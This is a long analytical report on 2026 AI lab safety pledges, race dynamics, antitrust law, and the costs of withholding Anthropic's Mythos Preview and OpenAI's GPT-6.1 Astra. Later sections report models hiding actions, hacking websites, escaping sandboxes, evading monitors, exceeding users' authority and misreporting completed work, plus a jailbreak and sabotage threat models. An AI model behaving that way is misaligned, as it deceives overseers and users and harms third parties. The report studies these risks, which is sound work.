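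Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to see it more favourably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They welcome the risk reports, although Anthropic largely assesses itself in them. Their main regrets are the loss of the credible warning that a real pause would have given governments, and the risk that other companies will now weaken their own promises without publishing anything in return.

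Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, and it wrote in February that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while careless ones continued, had not yet arisen. So the rewrite did not itself put a dangerous model on sale, but it did remove a public standard that staff, journalists and regulators could have used against the company if it later wanted to sell one.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

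OpenAI had already changed its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, in April 2025 to account for rivals' releases. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements in that area. It must first confirm the release and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

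This exception is narrower than Anthropic's new position, because OpenAI has to wait until a rival has acted, while Anthropic declined to commit itself in advance. But OpenAI's promise to stay safer than the rival gives limited protection if the rival is reckless. Suppose safeguards at two careful companies stop 95% of dangerous requests, and a third company releases a similar model whose safeguards stop 20%. Both careful companies could argue that the danger already exists and let their own rate fall to 40%, which is still twice the third company's.

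### A model of the race

Economists and philosophers described this pressure before any laboratory wrote such a policy. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first transformative AI.

Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The winner of a safe race gets 1, and everybody gets 0 in a disaster. A team that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. If *e* is 0, a team is just as happy for its rival to win, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

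In the first case, everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leading team is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake only by choosing a little less than *s* − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team therefore stays behind as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is higher than 1.

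When the lead is 0.3 and enmity is at its greatest, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity raises safety to 0.6 and cuts the risk to 40%. A leader that is further ahead can also take more care, which is roughly the reasoning behind Anthropic's promise to delay only when it has a clear lead.

If no team knows any capability, including its own, and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and *μ*, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1. More teams make the race more dangerous, because each has less chance of winning and so loses less by taking risks. When *μ* is 2 and enmity is at its greatest, two teams choose complete safety, while four choose a level of 0.5 and run a 50% risk of disaster.

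If the two perfectly safe teams in that example learn each other's capabilities, the average risk of disaster rises from zero to about 42%. When they know nothing about capabilities, cutting safety is certain to raise the risk of disaster but has only a small chance of changing who wins. Once they know that they are close, a small cut can decide the race. Outside evaluators could therefore make a race more dangerous if they revealed how far each laboratory had got. Information about rivals' precautions is different, because a laboratory needs it before it can safely promise to match them.

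### Two firms and one prize

A simpler example shows why a firm might abandon a pledge. Two firms compete for a prize worth *V*. The winner has a 5% chance of an accident if it was careful and a 20% chance if it was hasty, and an accident destroys the prize. If both firms are careful or both are hasty, each wins half the time, but a hasty firm beats a careful one 80% of the time. The table gives one firm's expected payoff.

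| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 0.475*V* | 0.19*V* |
| Firm is hasty | 0.64*V* | 0.40*V* |

The hasty firm gets 0.64*V* against a careful rival because it wins 80% of the time and avoids an accident in 80% of those wins. If it were careful too, it would get 0.475*V*. Against a hasty rival, a firm gets 0.40*V* if it is hasty and 0.19*V* if it is careful. Each firm therefore does better by being hasty, whatever its rival does. But if both are hasty, they get 0.40*V* each, less than the 0.475*V* each would get if both were careful.

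A firm that keeps a pledge to be careful while its rival hurries cuts its expected income by more than half, from 0.40*V* to 0.19*V*. The public still gains a little because the careful firm sometimes wins. The chance of an accident is 20% if both firms are hasty and 17% if one is careful. On these figures, one firm's restraint would make the world less safe only if it pushed the hasty rival's own accident risk above 23.75%. This might happen if the rival had been relying on the careful firm's safety research.

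Anthropic's argument is stronger against stopping altogether than against going more slowly. If one firm in the example stops, its hasty rival always wins, the risk goes back to 20%, and nobody is left to do the careful firm's research. Even a complete pause could do some good if it persuaded a government to act, as Williams and Freund suggest, but the example doesn't include a government.

The example also exaggerates the pressure by giving the loser nothing, since AI companies that come second can still sell a great deal. If the loser received half of *V* whenever the winner avoided an accident, a firm would gain only about 0.02*V* by hurrying against a careful rival, compared with 0.165*V* in the original.

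### Liability and binding rules

In the example so far, a firm that causes an accident loses only the prize it hoped to win, while the public might suffer far more. Suppose the law also makes that firm pay damages *D*. A hasty firm facing a careful rival causes an accident 16% of the time, while two careful firms each cause one 2.5% of the time. A firm facing a careful rival then does better by being careful if *D* is more than about 1.22*V*. If its rival is hasty, *D* has to exceed about 2.33*V*. When *D* is between these amounts, each firm will be careful if it trusts the other to be, so damages alone may not end the race.

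If the prize is worth $100bn, care becomes the better choice in every case once damages exceed $233bn. Anthropic held $131.7bn in June 2026, before its listing, which would have covered only about 57% of that, and a catastrophe might cost more. A firm that expects to go bankrupt will not worry about damages that exceed its assets. A law could require insurance, but insurers would have little experience to help them price it.

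A rule requiring both firms to be careful works differently because it applies before an accident happens. With perfect enforcement, each firm gets 0.475*V*, so both should welcome the rule. To deter haste, a fine must exceed 0.21*V* if inspectors always catch a hasty firm, and 0.42*V* if they catch it half the time. If the rule binds only one firm, that firm gets 0.19*V*, less than it would with no rule, which gives a law-abiding company a legitimate reason to oppose it.

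### Pauses and calls for restraint in 2026

Anthropic paused some of its work after dropping the pledge. On 31 August 2026, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments (simulated tasks for training models) for several weeks. OpenAI also paused some training that summer.

A firm in the two-firm example would never do this if care always lowered its chance of winning by 30 percentage points. But suppose a precaution slows a firm so little that a hasty firm beats a careful one only 55% of the time. The careful firm then gets about 0.43*V* against a hasty rival, more than the 0.40*V* it would get by also hurrying. Care is the better choice, whatever the rival does, as long as a hasty firm would beat a careful one less than about 58% of the time. Anthropic's pauses fit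 this pattern because they lasted weeks and covered only part of its training. They show that the company will give up some speed without waiting for an industry agreement, but not that it would give up its place among the leading developers.

In an essay on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei also called for placing outside evaluators inside laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. Altman agreed with the general aim and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported.

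Two firms might escape the race by making matching offers like Altman's. If each can see that the other is being careful, each can promise to stay careful only as long as the other does. In a race that continues over many models, a firm that breaks the arrangement gains once and then faces a rival that is no longer careful. The evaluators could make such promises believable by checking each firm's precautions, as long as they did not also tell the firms how close their rivals were. But one large company outside the arrangement could undo it.

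AI employees also called for restraint in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They have more influence than most campaigners because a laboratory cannot easily replace its researchers, as OpenAI's board learned in 2023. Many also own shares that could lose value in a slowdown, which makes their support for one more credible. Still, if staff left a laboratory in protest, a competitor might simply take its place.

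Anthropic's prospectus, published the month after Amodei's essay, gave investors a less ambitious version of it. Thezvi highlights the company's refusal to slow down alone and its central plan of "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI. The company warned that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. He also thinks that the company understated the danger and its willingness to pay for safety because it wanted to look like a normal business.

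In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, coming second brings little benefit. A company is in a similar position if it believes that the first to automate AI research will win the market. Its promise to slow down with others then matters only if they can all agree to do so, and the law makes such an agreement difficult.

### Competition law

In the United States, the Sherman Act bars competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the EU's main treaty contains a similar ban. If laboratories agreed to postpone new models or limit their research, customers could complain that the laboratories had conspired to deny them better products. American customers who win such a case can recover three times their losses.

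A safety motive may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and engineers who thought competition dangerous in their profession had to persuade Congress. A court might treat a narrow agreement on safety tests more leniently than a ban on price competition, but an agreement simply to release fewer or weaker models would be legally risky.

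Regulators have good reasons to be suspicious of safety agreements between competitors. In 1969 American carmakers settled a government case that accused them of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875m for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Laboratories could likewise use safety as an excuse to save on research and keep charging for old models. In the two-firm example, both firms expect higher profits when both take care, so a regulator could not tell from higher profits whether an agreement was a safety measure or a cartel.

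Companies have several options that don't involve an unlawful agreement. Each can set its own policy, including one that depends on what rivals do, as Anthropic's promises do. This still carries some risk, because American regulators can treat a public offer to hold back if others do the same as an invitation to collude. Companies can also develop technical safety standards through an open process, or lobby together for a law. The US Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961, even for laws that would reduce competition.

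Under the US Defense Production Act, officials can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and give participants a defence against competition claims. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. A law that made every laboratory wait would avoid such claims, because companies that merely obey a law have not agreed anything with each other.

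## Claude Mythos Preview, a model kept off general sale

In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, only to a few chosen organisations because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. Anthropic did this without any agreement with its rivals. Nine weeks later the public could buy a model of similar ability with safeguards added. Anthropic used Mythos Preview heavily in its own work throughout.

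### Project Glasswing

Fortune revealed the model's existence in March after draft blog posts leaked, and Anthropic announced it on 7 April. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that in tests, Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws the software's makers do not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Such a model can help a browser company find and fix its flaws, but it can also help criminals attack users before the fix reaches them.

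The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require Anthropic to withhold the model. The company judged that catastrophic risks remained low, and thought the risk from new biological weapons would have stayed low even after a general release. The policy does not list cyberattacks among its main threats, an omission that thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds odd.

Anthropic called the limited release Project Glasswing. About 40 organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, could use the model, but only for defensive security work. Nolan (2026) reports in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that Anthropic promised to cover the first $100m of their costs. That was about 29 hours of revenue at the company's annual run rate of $30bn.

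The project gave defenders a head start. Anthropic expected competitors to have similar models within six to 12 months, according to Leodex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*, which also reports that about 150 more organisations joined on 2 June. The expansion may explain why CNA's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* gives a total of about 200 organisations a week later, while The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* gives roughly 50. By then the project had found more than 10,000 possible serious vulnerabilities, though some may prove harmless when engineers check them.

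On 9 June Anthropic released an updated model in two versions. Fable 5 went on general sale, and Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity and biology safeguards, went only to vetted partners. The Next Web reports that the two share the same architecture. When a user asks Fable 5 for something risky in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a filter blocks its answer and the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually replies instead. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the company was releasing Fable 5 because it now had more confidence in its safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

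### The export order of 12 June

Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. US export law can apply to them because it treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export.

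The order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, and Americans could still have used the models. But Anthropic switched both models off for all customers because it had no easy way to restrict access by nationality, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) reports that the government acted after Amazon told it about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that gave access to Mythos 5. The White House was reportedly worried about China. Amazon owns shares in Anthropic and is one of its largest suppliers, so it had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the problem. If the account is right, someone found a dangerous gap in Anthropic's safeguards very soon after the company said it was confident in them.

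On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some government organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to a company notice that the blogger Willison (2026) reproduced.

A limit is more expensive for a laboratory when its competitors can keep selling their models, as they could during those 18 days. But this suspension was short, and Anthropic had planned to give subscribers Fable 5 at no extra charge until 22 June, so more than half of it fell within the free period. Businesses that paid by usage had to switch to an older Claude model or to a rival. Anthropic later warned investors that similar orders could follow and could cause "significant reputational harm", according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

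### Danger, scarce chips or publicity

Anthropic gave the model's cyber skills as the main reason for the limited release in April. Outsiders suggested two other motives.

Richard Whaling, a researcher at the security start-up Charlemagne Labs, told Nolan that he shared Anthropic's concerns about misuse but thought the company also lacked the chips to serve such a large model to everyone. Prices are some evidence of a chip shortage. Early estimates suggested Anthropic might charge Glasswing partners about five times as much for Mythos as for Opus, its previous top model. In June it charged only twice the price of Opus 4.8. Perhaps Mythos had become cheaper to run by then, or Anthropic had got more computing capacity.

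A shortage of chips doesn't explain the terms of access, however. A company short only of capacity could have sold access to the highest bidders for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic restricted its partners to defensive work and paid part of their bills. When it later sold Fable 5 to everyone, it blocked the cyber skills it had named in April as the danger.

The case that Anthropic withheld the model for publicity is that it was preparing to list on the stock market and gained a good deal of prestige. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence at Syracuse University, thought the project would help Anthropic's brand by appealing to companies' chief security officers. But inventing the danger would have been a large risk, since Microsoft, Apple and the other partners could test the model themselves. The export order is weaker evidence that the danger was real, because the government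 was already in a dispute with Anthropic, and in February the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models.

The model's danger is the best explanation for why Anthropic withheld it at all. A shortage of chips may well have affected how many partners Anthropic accepted and how long the public waited, and the good publicity made the decision easier.

OpenAI had faced similar suspicions in 2019, when Amodei still worked there. Some researchers thought it had exaggerated the danger of GPT-2, a text generator, to attract attention. OpenAI had withheld the full model for fear that people would use it to write convincing fake text. It published larger and larger versions over the following nine months and released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI lost no sales by waiting, because it had no products yet. Anyone could download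 the full model once it was released, so OpenAI could not have withdrawn it if the fears had proved right. Anthropic sells only online access to Fable 5, so it could switch the model off on the day the export order arrived.

### What nine weeks without sales cost

Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from $30bn in early April to more than $47bn in May. Nearly all of that growth came from other models, so Anthropic could afford to withhold Mythos Preview, but the growth doesn't show how much more the company would have earned by selling the model.

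Fable 5's later sales give a starting point for an estimate. More than two months after its release, it accounted for about 11% of American businesses' spending on Anthropic's products, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by International Business Times' *Anthropic's Priciest AI Model Struggles for Adoption as Cheaper Rivals Gain Ground*. The figure comes from the payments company Ramp's data on 70,000 companies. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.56bn, or about $127m a day. At that rate it earned $8bn in the 63 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5.

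The table shows estimates of the extra revenue Anthropic would have earned if Mythos Preview had been on sale for those 63 days. Customers might have paid for it on top of their usual spending, or spent less on Anthropic's older models.

| Mythos Preview's share of sales | Extra revenue if all the spending was new | Extra revenue if half replaced older Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| 11%, like Fable 5 | $1.0bn | $0.5bn |
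| 25% | $2.7bn | $1.1bn |
| 50% | $8.0bn | $2.7bn |

Fable 5's share may understate what Mythos Preview would have sold. Business customers had usually moved to a laboratory's most powerful model, and Mythos Preview would have arrived before rivals had anything as strong. But at five times the price of Opus, an unrestricted Mythos Preview might have found fewer buyers than Fable 5 did. If Whaling was right about the chips, selling it would also have left less capacity for Anthropic's other customers, so the cost of withholding it would have been lower still. A loss of $0.5bn to $3bn in revenue seems plausible, and the lost profit would be smaller because a large model is expensive to run.

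A longer delay could cost much more. In the quarter before its listing, Anthropic earned over 80% of its revenue from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If rivals overtake a model after six months, a nine-week delay uses up about a third of that time. Anthropic had a lead in April, so waiting cost it relatively little.

### What the safeguards cost

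Fable 5's filters seem to have cost Anthropic little. In the company's early data, at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5's answers, and in the rest the customer usually still got an answer from Opus 4.8. Penn admitted that the filters would block some harmless requests at first. The effect is probably larger for a few customers, since security firms and biology laboratories ask far more of the questions that trigger the filters than ordinary businesses do.

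The Next Web questions whether filters that affect fewer than 5% of sessions can prevent serious attacks. But that percentage is a poor measure of their quality, because very few customers are planning an attack. A filter that caught every attacker and nobody else would affect far fewer than 5%.

Businesses objected more to a new rule on data. Anthropic kept all prompts and responses from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to look for misuse. The rule applied even to customers whose contracts had promised zero data retention, meaning Anthropic would store nothing. Anthropic said it logged all human access in a record that reviewers could not alter, and automatically deleted the data after 30 days unless its safety systems had flagged it or the law required otherwise. A bank or hospital might still refuse to let another company store its clients' records. Microsoft, which resells Claude, reportedly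 told its employees the day after the launch not to use Fable 5 for work, according to Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk*.

In August OpenAI announced its own version of zero data retention. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, predicted that Anthropic would change its position because "they'll see it in the revenue", according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement at the start of September. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the change to customers' complaints.

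Under the new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers still keep the data for 30 days, but in storage they control. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers and let eligible ones use Fable 5 with zero data retention until the system was ready, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. An early version reached businesses in November. Automated checks look for signs of cyberattacks and alert both the customer and Anthropic, but Anthropic cannot read the conversations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. This should work well when a thief has stolen a customer's password, but it may work less well when the customer is the attacker, because Anthropic then has to rely on that customer to investigate.

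It is hard to say how many sales Anthropic lost because of the rule, since Fable 5 had other problems. Analysts and investors mainly blamed its slow adoption on its price and on older models being able to do most everyday work. thezvi names data retention among several reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter. Fable 5 costs twice as much as Opus 4.8, so the 11% of spending that goes to it pays for at most about 6% of the text that businesses run through Anthropic's models, assuming the other models they use cost no more than Opus.

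A customer who refused the rule could often buy an older Claude model, so Anthropic would lose only part of the sale. It would lose the whole sale if the customer left for OpenAI. At July's run rate of $65bn, each 1% of revenue that moved to a rival would cost Anthropic $650m a year. OpenAI's announcement made leaving easier, and Anthropic changed its rule within about a month.

### Earning from a model without selling it

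Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. They used it to write code, generate data, train other models and improve security, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). It could do many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days without AI, though not always reliably.

In August, Anthropic described "Model 2", an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Staff used both models heavily, and Anthropic said Model 2 was noticeably better for many internal tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not plan to release, and that Model 2 was one of them.

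According to thezvi, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could replace Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. It led by only 1.5 points on a broader measure of ability, about a month of normal progress. He suggests Anthropic may have built it specially for internal work, or held it back because it was dangerous or might help competitors catch up. Fable 5's slow sales also gave Anthropic less reason to launch another expensive model. If Model 2 is mainly a research tool, Anthropic may have given up very little by not selling it.

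A withheld model can be worth a lot to a laboratory if it speeds up research. Suppose it makes research 20% faster, so a 12-month project takes ten months. In the worked example at the start, investors expected sales worth $15bn and discounted future income at 20% a year. Bringing those sales forward by two months would add about $460m to their value, and more if it let the laboratory overtake a rival. The laboratory would have to subtract the cost of the chips that run the model from this gain.

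Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Neither figure separates withheld models from those on sale. The share of code is also a poor guide to the money saved, because people still have to decide what to build and check the result, and some of the code would not have been worth a programmer's time before.

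Internal use can make up for lost sales of one model far more easily than for lost sales of all models. It saves researchers time, but Anthropic still needs money to pay its chip suppliers. The company earns money from faster research mostly by selling a better model later, so a law that stopped all future sales would also remove most of the financial return from internal use.

### The risks of internal use

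Withholding Mythos Preview kept its cyber skills away from most criminals, but its maker still gave it important work. The *Alignment Risk Update* examined six ways in which the model could do serious harm from inside a company:

- deliberately doing poor work across safety research;
- undermining particular safety projects;
- hiding weaknesses in code that later models could exploit;
- corrupting the data used to train later models;
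- copying itself out of the company and operating independently;
- running inside the company without permission for a long time.

A model could do any of these without paying customers. Mythos Preview could not manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the actions on the list. Anthropic considered it very unlikely to do so. The company had found no sign of dangerous long-term goals in the model and thought its monitoring would probably catch serious sabotage. Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low, though higher than for earlier models.

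Anthropic also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, testing and security. It considered them acceptable for this model but not for a much more capable one. In rare cases, earlier versions of Mythos Preview had tried to hide what they were doing. Before giving staff wide access in February, the company spent 24 hours reviewing the model's behaviour. The review was short compared with the six weeks between internal use and the announcement, but Anthropic had not held such a review for any earlier model.

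By August Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". Axios reports that it cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In one set of tests, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites, according to thezvi. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old tests. Hacks like these harm website owners whether or not they are Anthropic's customers.

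Fewer people can also notice a model's faults when it is kept in-house. Anthropic trusted Mythos Preview partly because millions of conversations with the company's earlier models had revealed no hidden, consistent goals. A model that only 5,300 employees can use produces less varied evidence. Outside reviewers could make up for some of this, but thezvi notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an external review of the August report.

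A ban on sales alone could increase internal use, because chips that would have served customers would become available for research. A law could also cover internal use, for example by requiring safety tests before staff give a model access to important systems. Short tests would preserve most of the financial return from internal use, but a complete ban on using a withheld model would remove it.

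## GPT-6.1 Astra, a model shelved before release

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model itself behaved, whereas Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of what criminals might do with it. OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, in October. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had gone on sale only in September. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the new model.

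### What OpenAI's tests found

OpenAI designed GPT-6.1 Astra to carry out complex tasks with less human help. In tests, the model was less likely than its predecessor to give up when a task became hard. But it was more deceptive and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model also went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users what it had done.

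Jain said that safety always involves a trade-off, and the model's persistence may be connected with its faults. Suppose a user asks an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) to update a file that it has no permission to open. A model that gives up easily will stop, but a more persistent one might find another way in and then report only that it has finished.

It is hard to tell how serious the problem was. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the newspaper did not say which ones, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had also set a high standard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model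 running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack in 56% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6.1 Astra could therefore have behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra and still better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had sold that summer.

Press coverage attributes the decision to OpenAI and quotes Jain, but does not name the person or committee that made it. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, though managers don't need its permission to hold a model back. OpenAI did not set a later release date for GPT-6.1 Astra. A spokesperson said other models were in development and would come out soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. It is unclear from the coverage whether OpenAI kept using the shelved model internally, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

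### The training pauses

OpenAI shelved the model during a pause in training. The company had paused work several times since July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

| Period in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| From 20 July | The service that ran code for training, and research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | OpenAI soon restored a limited and more secure way to run code |
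| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Other research and work on products |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Smaller training runs and tests |
| 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of the most capable models, at least for tasks with outside tools | Sales and product launches |

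On 7 August OpenAI slowed the development of GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking ability and voluntarily told the US government that the release would be late, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The model still went on sale in early September.

The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates this to 2 September. But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI said it resumed work on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That would put the start on 20 September, so NDTV's date is probably missing a zero.

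The last pause has therefore ended, although OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. OpenAI now bars internet access during frontier training. Before resuming, it had AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws. In an earlier review, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

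OpenAI lost time and computing power to these pauses, but not sales. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the work it checks. Experts put the computing cost of investigating the Hugging Face attack at $4m to $15m, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Even the higher figure equals only about three hours of OpenAI's operating losses that quarter.

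Lost time could matter more if rivals kept developing their models. Anthropic said in August that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### What OpenAI sold instead

During the September pause OpenAI launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?*, it unveiled GPT-6.1 Sol at its developer conference, which opened the day after it confirmed the shelving. GPT-6.1 Sol cost developers $2 per million tokens (fragments of text) read and $10 per million written. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale at five times those prices. In October OpenAI added GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model for routine work such as processing invoices.

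OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, together with GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). OpenAI rates its hacking ability as "critical", the same level as GPT-6 Astra's. It is also the company's first public model with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for the launch. Neither article gives results for honesty or for staying within authorised limits, so they do not show whether OpenAI fixed the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra's release.

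OpenAI was without a new top model for 17 to 47 days, depending on when in October it would have launched GPT-6.1 Astra. The table uses invented percentages to estimate the lost revenue, and assumes that OpenAI was earning about $137m a day, or $50bn a year.

| Extra revenue GPT-6.1 Astra would have brought | Lost over 17 days | Lost over 47 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.1bn | $0.3bn |
| 20% | $0.5bn | $1.3bn |

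Even the largest figure is about 12% of OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss, and the lost profit would be smaller. The estimate leaves out customers who left for good. There may have been some, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook GPT-6 Astra on some programming tests before the successor arrived. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which had a lower price, also passed GPT-6 Astra on an overall index from the research firm Artificial Analysis.

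OpenAI gave up one product, continued to sell all the others and had a replacement within two months, so it could keep paying its staff and suppliers much as before. The case provides little evidence of how long investors would support a laboratory that could sell nothing new for years.

### Third-quarter results and two run rates

OpenAI's revenue rose about half between the second and third quarters, from $6.7bn to $10bn, after growing 18% in the previous quarter. Its operating loss still rose from $10.1bn to $10.9bn, because costs grew by about $4.1bn and revenue by only $3.3bn. The loss fell from 150% of revenue to 109%, according to Jin in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. These are adjusted figures, which usually leave out some costs, such as share-based pay.

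Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra cannot explain the quarter's loss, because the quarter ended two days after OpenAI confirmed the decision and the model would not have gone on sale until October.

It cannot explain the drop in OpenAI's reported run rate either. In late September the press put that month's figure near $70bn. On 8 October a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that it was almost $50bn, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). The gap came mainly from an attempt to compare OpenAI with Anthropic, whose figures include sales made through cloud companies such as Amazon. OpenAI leaves such sales out.

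Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated the higher number to investors, but according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026), investors calculated it themselves. They had estimated a run rate of $40bn for August using Anthropic's method, then added the 70% revenue growth that OpenAI reported to them, which gave roughly $70bn.

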